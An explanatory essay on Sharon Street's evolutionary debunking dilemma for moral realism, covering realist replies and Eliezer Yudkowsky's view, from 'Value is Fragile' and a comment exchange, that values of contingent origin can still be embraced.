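Street begins with the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Nearly everyone judges that their children's survival matters, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they have a reason to repay kindness. Creatures that judged the opposite would have left few descendants. She thinks the influence was indirect. Selection shaped simpler tendencies that we share with other animals, such as an urge to protect one's young, and our considered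 judgements grew out of them. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel that they should kill other males' offspring, and females might not hold it against them. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might care about our own survival only as far as it served the community.

A realist has to explain how evolution's influence on our values relates to the independent truths about value. If there is no relation, Street argues, forming value judgements is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive by luck, but most of our judgements would probably be wrong. She argues that careful thought doesn't solve the problem, because we can only test some of our value judgements against others, and the same influences shaped them all.

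Suppose instead that there is a relation, and that selection favoured ancestors who could see what was truly valuable. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks there is a better one. Judging that they ought to help those who helped them led our ancestors to act in ways that left more descendants, whether or not the judgement was true. The judgement linked a situation with a useful response, much as a reflex pulls your hand away from something hot. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't need the independent truths. Beliefs about fires and cliffs are different, since we can't explain why they were useful without assuming that there were fires and cliffs.

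Street's argument doesn't depend on how long a description of our values would be. She says she needs only the counterfactual claim that different tendencies would have led to different judgements. If humans and her examples of lions, bonobos and social insects were the only four possibilities, two bits would be enough to record which one occurred. She also applies her argument to the badness of pain, which is about as simple as a value can be. A creature that cared only about pleasure, because pleasure had been correlated with reproduction, would face the same dilemma.

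The claim that evolution would have to be very lucky to arrive at the truth needs only a handful of short judgements. Street lists six common judgements about reasons and the reverse of each, which makes 64 possible combinations. If one combination were true and evolution produced one of them without regard to truth, the chance of getting all six right would be 1 in 64. A longer list would lower the odds further without changing the argument.

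Street's argument also doesn't require that evolution could easily have given us different values. Even if a realist showed that evolution would produce human-like values on every replay, they would still have to explain why those values were the true ones. Her argument rests on the claim that our values depended on what helped our ancestors reproduce, not on an independent truth.

Realists have disputed the dilemma. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts are all flawed. Another reply is that although selection didn't aim at the truth, it still pushed us towards a true belief if it led us to think pain is bad and pain really is bad. This shows that realism is consistent with our evolutionary history, though it doesn't give someone who doubts that pain is bad a new reason to believe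 it.

Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of creatures that value things, not that nothing is valuable. On this view, breaking a bone is bad because we evolved to take it as bad and that judgement holds up when we examine it in light of our other judgements. She also thinks that any good causal explanation of our values that left out independent truths would raise the same dilemma, not only Darwin's.

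### Contingent values that people keep

Yudkowsky accepts that human values had a contingent origin, but this does not make him less committed to them. In *Value is Fragile*, he attributes them to "the morally miraculous stupidity of evolution". He adds that he felt less ashamed of the values that seemed provincial once he understood that those he had thought of as universal also existed only in human brains.

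In a comment on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that we call evolution's path fortunate because we judge it by the values it gave us. Every species that liked its own values could say the same of its history. He also argued that changing human values for the better requires a standard of improvement, and that the only one we have is in our own brains.

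This made another commenter uneasy. He imagined a person and a paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, regarding each other with the same horror. Yudkowsky's position allows for this symmetry, because on his view an action is justified if it serves what people care about on reflection, even if no argument would persuade the machine. Realists want a justification that doesn't depend on what anybody cares about. By that standard, Street's dilemma is as much a problem for a single evolved value as for a thousand.
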